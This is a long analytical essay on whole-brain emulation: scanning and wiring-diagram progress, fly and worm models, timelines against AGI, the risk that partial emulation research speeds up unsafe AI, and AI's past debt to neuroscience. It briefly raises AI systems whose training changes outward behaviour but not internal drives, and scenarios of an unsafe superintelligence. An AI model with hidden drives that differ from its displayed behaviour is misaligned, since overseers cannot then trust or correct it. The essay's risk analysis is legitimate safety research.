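Neurons change on several timescales. They respond electrically to their inputs within milliseconds. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over about a second, and more durably over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones.

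The electrical part of brain emulation is the most tractable. The equations have been known for decades, and experimenters can check a model's predictions against recordings almost immediately. This part also seems to tolerate errors, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The main open question is how detailed each model neuron has to be, which researchers can study in flies and worms.

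The update rules are harder, mostly because they are difficult to measure. To find out how experience changes a synapse, a researcher needs to see the same synapse before and after, but the methods that reveal enough detail destroy the tissue. Neurons in a dish can be easier to follow, though the setting is artificial. Existing models of plasticity reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in standard patterns, and nobody knows whether they also hold for ordinary brain activity.

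The slower changes also depend on chemistry that these models omit, including which genes a cell switches on and which proteins it makes. Small differences in this chemistry can matter a lot. Benzodiazepines, for example, impair memory formation, and common antidepressants alter emotional processing. The memo's author infers that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably be coherent but would diverge from the original, much as a person might after years on a drug. This divergence might be tolerable in a research assistant. Larger errors could push the emulation into states that no living brain can enter.

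One way to find the rules is to grow many neurons, stimulate them in different ways, and destroy them at set times to read their molecular state. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Most of this cost might apply only to the first emulation, because differences between people probably lie mostly in their wiring rather than in the rules.

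Recordings of whole-brain activity would help, but for mammals they are further off than wiring diagrams. According to Schons's guide, the best single-cell recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, half of those in the worm and 2% of those in a mouse. He thinks complete recordings from mice may not come until late this century, if ever. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend working out how function follows from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying what they learn to mammals. The plan is sensible, but human emulation would have to wait until researchers succeed with the worm or the fly.

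### What the worm and the fly have shown

Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but they still cannot emulate the animal. The most advanced attempt is BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, so that what the worm senses and how it moves affect each other. The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag. Schons calls the range of behaviour in such worm models limited and often inaccurate, though he admires how much their builders did with little money. Unlike a real worm, BAAIWorm cannot learn to associate a smell with food, because its synapses are fixed. It also does not reproduce any individual worm.

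Part of the difficulty is that neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and tracked how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because some neurons release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who appears in the McGovern Institute's feature, wants to supplement the wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

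Work on the fruit fly looks more impressive. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that hopes to emulate a mouse and eventually a human, released a video of a virtual fly that moves around, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. According to Futurism, a co-founder claimed this was the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. He also called it a copy of a biological brain.

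Eon had combined two existing simulations, one of a fly's brain and one of its body. The body simulation was NeuroMechFly, a physics model from Lausanne. Philip Shiu, now a senior scientist at Eon, published the brain model with colleagues in 2024. They connected about 125,000 simple model neurons according to a real fly's wiring diagram, then fed in artificial taste signals. The activity spread to neurons that real flies need to begin feeding, and the researchers reported 95% accuracy in predicting motor responses.

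The 2024 result is evidence that wiring and very simple neuron models can be enough to predict how some circuits respond to a stimulus. The video adds less evidence because NeuroMechFly can walk and groom using control methods built by its designers, so lifelike movement does not show how much the brain model controls. Feeding and grooming are also short, stereotyped acts. The connections in the brain model do not change with experience, so the simulated fly cannot learn, and nobody has shown that it behaves like one particular fly over days.

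Eon's co-founder argues that emulating a mouse is now only a question of scale. Scale alone would be a serious obstacle, since a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly and no complete wiring diagram. But the update rules are also missing, and neither greater scale nor Eon's fly provides them. The MIT researchers, who were discussing emulation in general rather than Eon's fly, are more cautious. Ila Fiete, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences, finds early work from connectomes promising but expects it to be difficult to extend to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says that the field has no agreed standard for when a model is good enough.

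Larger simulations exist, but they are based on less biological data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Without a connectome, modellers have to fill in most of the wiring from averages and data on cell types. The human-scale simulation of 2024 took its wiring from an MRI scan of one of its authors and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. These projects show that large computers can run large networks, but not whether those networks think like the animals they represent.

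### Stanford's digital twin

In November 2026 Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which sounds much closer to human emulation. The project aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Private donors are funding it, and Stanford has declined to disclose the amount. Nine days after the launch, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team still needed an ethics board's approval before it could recruit anyone.

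The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to record participants in two scanners, one after the other, as they watch scenes, listen, remember and describe what they experienced. One scanner, a powerful MRI machine, shows where brain activity occurs to within about a millimetre, but it is slow. The other, a helmet that detects the magnetic fields of firing neurons, follows activity by the millisecond but locates the source poorly. The team's "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model that has to match both kinds of recording, as well as the person's behaviour, will yield a picture of brain activity as fine as surgeons could get from electrodes inside the head.

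Even if the hypothesis is right, the model would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense rather than a whole-brain emulation, because it would learn to predict a brain's activity without recovering the connections behind it. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and many ways of wiring them could produce the same readings outside the skull. The model could still help in choosing treatments, one of the project's stated aims.

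The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view of digital twins in general. They argue that the main limit is how well scientists can measure a living brain, and that human twins will probably combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics and whole-brain scans. Stanford's project could succeed completely by 2031 without much changing the date of the first true emulation.

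### Forecasts for emulation and for AI

The 2008 roadmap gave dates mainly for computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that computers would be able to run a human brain as a network of spiking neurons by about 2019, with detailed electrical models of each neuron by 2033, and with the chemistry inside cells by 2044. The 2024 simulation suggests that the first date was close for hardware. Emulation did not follow, because no one had a brain scan or the rules for running it.

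Schons thinks people alive today may well see the first human emulation. He rules out the next few years but considers the "next few decades" likely. He thinks emulations of simple animals such as flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. The memo's author largely agrees, but takes the human forecast to mean a generic brain with fixed synapses. Schons may mean more than that, since he lists changes in wiring among the parts any viable emulation must include. If so, his forecast is more optimistic than the memo's author assumes, because he can point to falling scanning costs but has no comparable trend for the rules that update synapses.

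More funding could bring the date forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and dedicated spending is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the memo. Spending on the scale of AI investment would make a real difference, but the memo's author doubts anyone will provide it before AI reaches human level.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems of any design, not only brain emulations, that are capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the chance that people would have created such a system was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to achieve it first. If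 a human emulation would be conscious, these figures imply that the chance of one by 2040 is below 40%, and probably well below it.

In the same survey, 89% of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI). Caviola and Saad caution that this may mostly reflect confidence that AGI will come soon. They also recruited many people who already took digital minds seriously, so respondents probably leaned toward early dates for conscious machines.

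Forecasts for AGI are earlier than those for emulation, though they vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people across many fields. It reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models of computing growth centre on the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for a stricter standard, machines that outperform people at every task. But that survey was done in 2023, and its median was 13 years earlier than the one from the year before.

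A mouse project that began now and kept to Schons's schedule would produce a wiring diagram of a mouse brain around 2031. A human emulation would also require the update rules and a wiring diagram of a brain more than a thousand times larger. It would arrive before AGI only if AGI took until about the middle of the century or later, or if somebody spent far more on emulation than anyone does today. Neither is impossible. The survey median of 2047 falls within Schons's "next few decades", so people who expect slow progress in AI have more reason to take an emulation-led explosion seriously than people who expect AGI within ten years.

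### The delay after human-level AI

Advanced AI might itself complete the work needed for human brain emulation. It could trace neurons almost for free, design better experiments and find ways to simulate molecules with less computing power. The memo estimates that if such AI existed tomorrow, a human emulation would take about six months, provided everything went right the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion, but says it would more likely take over a year.

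The time is spent on physical work that has to be done in sequence. To learn the update rules, laboratories would have to grow neurons, which take at least several months to mature. Accurate molecular simulations might replace some of those experiments, but they currently cost a thousand to ten thousand times as much per measurement.

The next step would be to emulate mice. Scanning destroys the brain, so technicians who discover afterwards that they failed to stain an important protein cannot go back and stain it. A careful team would therefore scan and emulate at least one whole mouse brain, and probably several, before scanning a human one. Two months is an optimistic estimate for each round of building, testing and correcting. Some teams would also want to try monkeys.

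Scanning a human brain would take at least several weeks, because chemicals need time to fix, expand and stain the tissue. Beyond that minimum, more equipment would shorten the scan. A one-year scan would require about 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers, and a three-month scan would require roughly four times as many of each. AI can plan the factory that builds the microscopes, but the factory still has to obtain the parts.

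Testing also takes time, because an emulation might seem normal for a week but go wrong over a year. The memo's hardware estimates allow at most about five times human speed, and even at that speed an emulation would need about ten weeks to live through a year.

A superintelligent AI might find a shortcut, such as scanning a living brain without cutting it up. The memo's author doubts this because light scatters in deep tissue, MRI loses signal at finer resolutions, and any method would have to extract petabytes of information without damaging the cells. These are good reasons to doubt known methods but weaker evidence against methods nobody has thought of, so the estimate of a year is less secure for a superintelligence than for AI of about human ability.

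Whether a year matters depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. In Forethought's example of a relatively weak feedback loop, software became about thirty times better in less than a year, and an emulation that arrived after that would arrive during an intelligence explosion. If progress slowed after AI reached the human level, or if governments agreed to hold it there for several years, laboratories would have time to grow neurons, test mice and scan a person first.

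## Would unfinished brain emulations speed up other AI?

An emulation that arrives after AGI cannot start the first intelligence explosion, but research toward it might still make that explosion happen sooner. AI developers could borrow from unfinished emulations, which would exist earlier and cost far less to run than complete ones. If each synapse took one byte, the synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would fill less than 1% of the memory on one H100 chip, while a whole human emulation would need thousands of chips.

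### Bostrom's coupling and Eth's three routes

Bostrom applies the idea of technology coupling to emulation in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thinks that people who try to build an emulation may get brain-like AI instead, and that this would probably be bad. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he writes that the technology would allow a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind before anyone could copy a person accurately. Even before the crude emulation, efforts at emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

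Participants in a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, tentatively concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. Their main reason was that doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why brain-like AI might be less safe than either conventional AI or whole-brain emulation. A brain-like system would be messier than a conventional one, so its designers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. But it would not come with compassion already in place, as an emulation of a compassionate person might. Eth plots expected safety against likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve, which dips for brain-like AI and rises to its highest point at full emulation. The curve reflects his judgement, not data, and its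 high end depends on emulations being trustworthy, which people dispute.

Eth accepts that the technologies are coupled, but he thinks the right kind of research could favour emulation. Brain-like AI requires more conceptual understanding than emulation does, but less detail. A designer who understands a general principle of the brain can ignore most of its molecules and invent substitutes for whatever remains mysterious, but someone building an emulation has to know what the parts do. Eth therefore recommends work on nanoscale neural probes, hypothetical devices that would record activity inside living brains at the scale of a synapse. He thinks emulation is unlikely without these probes, but that brain-like AI could probably be built without them. Sandberg and Bostrom disagree that emulation depends on such probes, and their roadmap relies on scanning dead tissue and experimenting on neurons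 in the laboratory.

The probes would also help brain-like AI arrive before conventional AI, which Eth does not want. But he argues that emulation and brain-like AI have so much in common that they would probably arrive close together, while conventional AI might come much earlier or much later than both. A few years' help is more likely to change which technology comes first when the gap between them is small, so on balance the probes might still make brain-like AI less likely to come first.

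This works only if emulation has a real chance of arriving before brain-like AI. If anyone who could emulate a brain could already have built brain-like AI from the same knowledge, emulation would never come first, and the probes would only make brain-like AI arrive sooner.

### The case against emulation research

A critic of brain emulation research objected in a 2026 online essay to the work that would come before a finished emulation. The critic would welcome a finished one, because a human mind in software might improve its own intelligence and then find a way to prevent other AI from killing everyone. But the critic estimated that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that a programme that makes any progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

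The usual coupling argument is that partial brain emulations will come first, and that AI developers will find them useful and get hold of them. The critic adds that most projects will stall before they produce a person. If all of this is right, the expected effect of emulation research is harmful until the work is nearly complete.

The critic sees a precedent in AI safety research. People who wanted to make advanced AI safe had to study how it might work, and the critic believes their publications helped others build more capable systems without solving the safety problem. The critic admits to forming these opinions recently and being far from an expert in neuroscience.

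### Which parts would come first?

Some partial results will almost certainly come before a whole emulation, because neuroscience advances unevenly. Some methods cover a lot of tissue coarsely and others cover a little in detail. Some cells are rare, some regions are hard to reach, and the processes that matter take anything from milliseconds to weeks. More money would speed up most of this work, but the hardest problems would still take longer than the easiest. The critic's imagined exception, a scanner that produces no brain data during the first 95% of its development and then produces all of it at once, is therefore unrealistic.

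The order in which researchers work out the parts of an emulation matters because some parts are more useful to AI developers than others. So far, researchers have made the most progress on wiring diagrams and the electrical responses of neurons, which reveal little about how brains learn, and the least on the update rules, which might reveal a great deal. The partial results that exist now are therefore probably among the less dangerous ones.

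That could change well before anyone finished a human emulation. Laboratories could learn the update rules from mice and from neurons grown in a dish, but they would still have to scan and trace a human brain. At present rates of progress, scanning and tracing could take decades longer than learning the rules, and in the meantime AI developers could try the rules in their own systems.

In the debate about the essay, one participant argues that a sensible project would start with flies, move on to mice and perhaps small primates, and catch most of its mistakes long before it emulated a person. An emulated mouse, the participant adds, would not become superintelligent however long it ran. The critic agrees that a mouse left to itself would not, but worries that other people could take the emulated cortex, make it many times larger and train it with ordinary machine learning. If that failed,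 they could try again with the next animal. The participant replies that a superintelligence grown from a chimpanzee would probably treat people better than one grown from a language model. That may not be true of a chimpanzee's cortex that somebody has enlarged and retrained to make money, even if it is true of a faithful emulation.

### What a developer could take from a patch of cortex

Suppose a laboratory builds an accurate model of the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that researchers have already mapped. The model predicts when each neuron will fire and how the synapses will change over a week of experience. Nobody can do this today, but a serious attempt at emulation would have to build something like it along the way.

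The update rules would be the most valuable part. Developers train today's neural networks by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error in the output and adjusting all the connections to reduce it. This works very well but usually takes an enormous number of examples. A synapse in a brain can use only the signals that reach it, yet animals learn some things from very little experience. If developers could learn from the model how this happens, they could perhaps write the rule in a few lines of code and put it into an artificial network, leaving out the spikes, cell shapes and everything else about the mouse. Because the patch is so small, many laboratories could afford to run thousands of variations on it.

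The arrangement of the cells might also be useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety and neuroscience researcher, believes that the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. If he is right, a circuit that learns to see may be much like one that learns to plan elsewhere in the cortex, and a developer could try joining many copies of the patch. A developer could even use the patch without understanding it, by building an ordinary network around it and training the two together.

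For Byrnes, the dangerous discovery would be how a brain works out something new, not what it already knows. What the mouse had learned about edges and movement would be almost worthless to anyone who already had a good computer vision system. If the model predicted only firing, with the synapses fixed, it would contain little else of use.

Even with the update rules, the developer would have to design substitutes for the brain structures missing from a cubic millimetre of tissue. The sample contains only fragments of the long-range connections between regions. It contains none of the hippocampus, which helps form memories of events, and none of the deep structures that signal reward, so nothing in it would determine what is worth learning. The update rules might also run slowly on AI chips, which are built to multiply large tables of numbers, or be no better than existing training methods.

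Some sceptics think that even perfect knowledge of neurons would help a developer build brain-like AI about as little as knowledge of transistors helps a programmer build conventional AI. That claim seems too strong, because evolution shaped neurons to produce intelligence, whereas transistors weren't designed for that purpose, and because the brain is a working example of how to put neurons together. The patch would supply part of that example, which would give a developer a promising line of research. How much to expect from it depends partly on how much AI has gained from neuroscience before.

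### Why machine learning fills the gaps with the wrong thing

Engineers on an emulation project who cannot measure some part of the brain will be tempted to train a substitute for it. The critic thinks this would make the system more capable much faster than it would make it more human, because engineers can measure capability more easily than humanlikeness.

A team might have good models of how neurons fire but not know how the brain turns the day's experiences into lasting memories. It could put an artificial network in place of the unknown process and train it until the emulation can recall the next day what it learned the day before. Recall is easy to test and improve. But in a person, the same process also affects which grudges fade, which habits form and how affection grows, and no one has recorded a human brain changing over months in enough detail to train on. Very few of the many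 mechanisms that would pass the memory test would also change the person's character as the real process does.

The team could train on human behaviour as well as on memory tests. That would help the emulation speak and act like a human in familiar situations, but two systems that work differently inside can behave alike in training and differ later. The emulation might end up with an excellent memory and a personality that gradually becomes less human. The team would also have shown others how to combine components from a brain with artificial ones, and they could keep improving the combination without caring whether it remained human.

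Researchers have already used training to build fruit fly models. According to the critic, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) set parameters by training their model to perform a task, while Cowley and colleagues (2024) fitted theirs to overall function. These were reasonable ways to study a fly. A measured wiring diagram also limits what training can change, because it fixes which cells can influence which others. Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, as Zanichelli and colleagues prefer, is safer still, because the training relies on biology rather than on success at a task.

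The critic worries that, although this safer method has worked for properties such as synapse strength, there is no comparable evidence for the slower changes in shape and gene activity on which learning depends. The temptation to train for performance would therefore be greatest for learning, where a better-than-human substitute would also be most useful to an AI developer.

### Could a closed project prevent the results from spreading?

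Scientists normally publish what they find, and some supporters of emulation want AI developers, among others, to use it. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons describes brain models as a tool for studying the computational solutions nature has found, so that people can use them elsewhere. Well-funded groups are also looking for such solutions. The critic points to Flourish, a company with about $500 million. One of its neuroscientists says it wants to collect brain data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The critic adds that Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding.

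A closed project would try to do all the research in private and release nothing until a human emulation was running. The critic considers this implausible, mostly because the project would be so large and take so long. Scanning a human brain within a year would take at least twice as many laboratory workers as there are people working directly on brain emulation today. The project would have to hire much of the field, train many newcomers, and keep them all quiet for years, including those who left. Its suppliers would know roughly what it was doing. It would also lose the help of outside scientists, which a project this difficult would badly need.

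Secrets can also spread without anyone revealing a technical detail. If a company learned that a rival had emulated a mouse, it would know the problem was solvable and might guess which methods had worked. That knowledge alone could persuade investors to pay for a second attempt.

A more limited form of secrecy might work. A laboratory could publish its scanning methods and wiring diagrams and withhold only what it learned about how synapses change. This would mostly delay other developers rather than stop them, since a rich company could afford the necessary experiments. The 2026 memo's lower estimate of their cost is a fifth of Flourish's reported funding, though its higher estimate far exceeds that funding.

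The critic makes one exception, for a case in which Flourish or a similar group has already worked out how the brain learns but has not yet turned the discovery into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and with fewer problems to solve, it could be smaller and easier to keep secret. It might be worth racing to add the wiring of a human brain and finish the emulation before someone builds the dangerous AI.

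### Copying without understanding

Another proposal is to copy the brain without working out how it thinks, so that AI developers have nothing to learn from the work. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports a workshop discussion of this between Sandberg and Randal Koene, founder of the whole-brain emulation foundation Carboncopies. Koene had opened the workshop with the worry that research toward emulation might reveal crucial insights into intelligence and so make possible a superintelligent AI that would otherwise never have existed. He and Sandberg concluded that this need not happen, since builders could reproduce the low-level workings of neurons without learning much about the algorithms that the neurons carry out.

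Language models are some evidence that people can have a complete copy of something complicated without understanding it. Developers can read every number in a language model as it runs, but they still cannot fully explain how it produces its answers. One participant in the 2026 debate expects a scanned brain to be just as hard to understand.

Byrnes, however, thinks that emulation without understanding is impractical, and explains some of his reasons in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He compares it to running an old video game by simulating the individual transistors of the original machine. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game Pong in real time that way. Programmers instead work out what the circuits do and write simpler software that does the same thing. A brain emulator would need similar shortcuts, and taking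 them safely requires knowing what you can leave out.

The critic also observes that people who think emulation is feasible usually respond to the objection that it is too hard by proposing to simplify it. They suggest modelling neurons more crudely, reusing one good model across the whole cortex, or training the difficult parts. Each of these is a step away from pure copying. A project could avoid them all if it had a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer that could simulate them, but nobody is going to have either.

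AI developers could use a copied brain even if nobody understood how it worked. A machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and a developer can train a larger network around that piece without knowing why it works. Developers have likewise improved language models enormously without understanding them. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to produce predictive models of neural circuits and to help create a new, function-based definition of "understanding" the brain. If a model that predicts what a circuit does counts as understanding the circuit, then copying a circuit well enough may be nearly the same as understanding it well enough.

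Koene and Sandberg are therefore right that having an emulation would not by itself explain how it works, but unfinished emulations could speed up other AI even if nobody understood them. Their conclusion is more reassuring about wiring diagrams, which are hard to use without knowing what the connections do, than about working models that learn.

The remaining way to emulate a brain without revealing anything that would speed up other AI is to deliberately leave out the update rules and emulate only fast electrical activity. The critic replies that an emulated person who could think for a minute and learn nothing would be about as useful as today's language models. Leaving out the update rules would therefore make the project safer but remove most of the reason for doing it.

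### Mapping the brain's innate drives

Byrnes agrees with the critic that a project aimed at a true human emulation would do more harm than good, but he disagrees about connectomics, the mapping of neural connections. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he hopes scientists will understand the cortex later rather than sooner. He still supports mapping whole brains because he expects the maps to reveal more about human motives than about intelligence.

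Byrnes's argument depends on dividing the brain into two parts. The cortex does most of the learning, and since it is fairly uniform, scientists can study it in small samples. They have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as a map of one cubic millimetre of it. Byrnes doubts that a map of the whole brain would add much, because it would show what an animal had learned by the time it died, not how it learned it.

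The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the core of the innate drives, such as those that make people seek company or feel compassion. Byrnes describes it as an irregular collection of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten groups a year, and at that rate three thousand would take three centuries. A connectome could help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it would not identify the cells responsible for compassion.

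Byrnes also thinks that AI developers will not research innate drives themselves. They need good learning algorithms to build AGI, but they can build it without knowing how evolution made people care about one another. Research on learning algorithms will therefore happen eventually, even without safety researchers, but research on innate drives may not happen in time unless somebody deliberately pursues it.

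Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* makes a similar case for public investment. The brain fragments researchers have mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers of language models rely on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Marblestone and Payne fear this may change the models' outward behaviour without changing their internal drives.

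Some people who like the idea expect it to take a long time. In a comment on *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a researcher who had recently started in the field agrees that the regions outside the cortex may be the most interesting, but thinks Byrnes is too hopeful about how soon the maps will arrive. Byrnes has more recently suggested that a basic human connectome might exist around 2040, or in 2050 or later if funding is poor. He wants the work to begin now because it takes so long and researchers will then need years to interpret the map.

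### The critic's answer to Byrnes

The critic argues that if a project reaches a human emulation, something dangerous must have appeared along the way. This argument doesn't require predicting which kind of research would produce the danger, and the critic does not claim to know that connectomics would speed up AI. A wiring diagram alone would not produce an emulation, so the argument does not settle whether wiring diagrams are harmful.

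The critic is still suspicious of Byrnes's proposal. A whole-brain connectome would include the cortex, and publishing it would probably make it easier for others to build partial brain emulations. The critic also remembers other researchers who accepted a little acceleration of AI in return for a lot of progress on safety and, in the critic's view, delivered mainly the acceleration. Funders could not tell the good proposals from the bad ones. The critic compares them to customers at a used-car lot who know there is probably a good car somewhere but can't identify it, and who would do better to shop elsewhere. Byrnes answers that a bad record justifies examining each proposal sceptically, but not rejecting all of them. He would demand a large, but not infinite, safety benefit in exchange for any acceleration of AI.

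Byrnes and the critic also disagree about whether a map of innate drives would help. The critic suspects that the research is safe because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, and thinks it will fail for the same reason. The critic argues that a mind may change its values as it becomes much more intelligent, and that studying only its drives would not reveal which values would survive. Byrnes thinks it is too demanding to require that knowledge. Each generation of humans hands the world to the next without being able to predict what it will do, and he would be satisfied with a superintelligence that had a good disposition.

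This disagreement stems from a difference about strategy. The critic thinks that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay dangerous AI considerably, and doubts that anyone will learn to make it safe in the near future. That is a reason to oppose research that could shorten the delay even slightly. Byrnes thinks that nobody can stop basic AI research everywhere, so people will eventually have to make superintelligence safe, and starting early improves their chances. On this view, there is reason to accept a small risk for a better chance of solving the safety problem.

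Byrnes has the better argument about the maps he wants most. A project that began with the deep regions would reveal little about how the cortex learns, and it would cost less than mapping the whole brain. But his argument does not support measuring the update rules of cortical synapses. That measurement is needed for an emulation but not for a map of innate drives.

### How likely must success be?

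The critic's premises are mostly plausible, but they do not show that emulation research is harmful on balance. That also depends on how large the harm and the benefit would be. Let $q$ be the probability that partial results reach AI developers and speed them up, and let $H$ be the amount by which this would raise the probability of an existential catastrophe. Let $p$ be the probability that the project finishes in time to help, and let $B$ be the amount by which a finished emulation would lower the probability of catastrophe. The research is worthwhile only if

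$$pB > qH, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{qH}{B}.$$

If $q$ is one half, $H$ is one percentage point and $B$ is ten points, the project needs more than a 5% chance of finishing in time. If $H$ is a tenth of a point, it needs more than a 0.5% chance. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities.

The timelines for AI and for emulation suggest that $p$ is low, and give some reason to think that $H$ is low too. One participant points out that AI companies are already improving their systems quickly without any help from brains, so a leak from an emulation project might hardly matter. The critic replies that supporters of emulation cannot rely on this argument. They want an emulated human because they think a human mind can do something important that AI cannot yet do, and an emulation project would have to put that ability into a computer before it finished emulating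 a person.

The reply succeeds against people who expect emulations to outdo conventional AI, but it does not show that the leak would come at a time when it could do harm. If developers reach AGI by conventional means before anyone learns the brain's update rules, emulation research will have done little good or harm. The risk from partial emulations is greatest if conventional AI stops improving because it lacks an idea found in the brain, or if governments hold it back for a long time.

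Unfortunately, emulation would also be most useful in the second case. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that most of the value of investing in emulation before AGI comes from a narrow scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature and emulations then greatly reduce existential risk. The author considers both unlikely. Even then, the benefit might not last, since *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* hypothesizes that something more productive would replace whole-brain emulations almost as soon as they existed.

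Such a moratorium would have to cover more than large training runs, because a few people with modest computers can come up with a better learning algorithm. The critic fears that emulation researchers would keep producing such ideas, without calling their work AI research, while everyone else had agreed to stop. A government that wanted to use the pause to develop emulations could allow scanning and tracing to continue but treat measurements of how the cortex learns as AI research. But the emulation project would eventually need those measurements, and the government would have to decide who could see them.

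## How much AI has gained from the study of the brain

People who fear that emulation research would speed up other AI assume that developers can use what neuroscientists learn. Developers have done so before, though less often than the term "neural network" suggests. In some of the best-known cases, engineers found the idea before neuroscientists did.

### Vision, reward and replay

The clearest example of AI gaining from neuroscience is the convolutional network, the design that came to dominate computer vision in the 2010s. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others responded to the same angle anywhere within a small region, as if each were pooling the signals of many simpler cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modelled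 on the two kinds of cell, so that it could recognise a shape wherever the shape appeared. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of similar design to read handwritten digits.

Neuroscience led here, but it supplied an arrangement of cells, not a way of learning. LeCun's group trained the network with backpropagation, an error-correcting calculation that developers still use and that owes little to the study of the brain. The network also applies the same connection strengths at every position in the image. This saves much training, but separate synapses in a brain have no obvious way to stay equal. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites Gershman (2024) for the point that even this, the strongest example of borrowing from the brain, was biologically implausible from the outset. The borrowing was also slow, with about half a century between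 the recordings in cats and the widespread success of convolutional networks.

With dopamine, the order was reversed. In 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict reward. Let $V(s)$ be the reward the program expects from situation $s$ onward. If it receives a reward $r$ and moves to situation $s'$, its prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

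where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program raises $V(s)$ when $\delta$ is positive and lowers it when $\delta$ is negative, so it can learn that a chess position is bad without waiting to lose the game. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like $\delta$. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to come, their firing drops. The discovery confirmed an algorithm that was nearly a decade old. Sutton had drawn on psychologists' studies of how animals behave and on a mathematical technique for planning, so AI owed something to research on animals in this case, but little to research on their brains.

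It is harder to tell whether experience replay came from neuroscience. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin had learning programs store their past experiences and train on them again, because new experience was hard to collect. Two years later Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together again as it slept. When DeepMind used replay in its Atari-playing programs in the 2010s, people often described the method as inspired by the hippocampus. Neuroscientists had suspected before 1992 that the brain did something similar, so their work may have had some influence, but the difficulty of collecting data is enough to explain why an engineer would think of replay.

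### Counting the debt

An appendix to the memo sorts twenty major deep learning innovations by how closely they are connected to neuroscience. Only two, the idea of a neural network (1958) and the convolutional network, have a strong connection, meaning that neuroscience was a direct cause. Five have a weak one, including temporal-difference learning and experience replay. The other thirteen have none, including backpropagation, the transformer design behind today's language models, and training on people's ratings of a model's answers.

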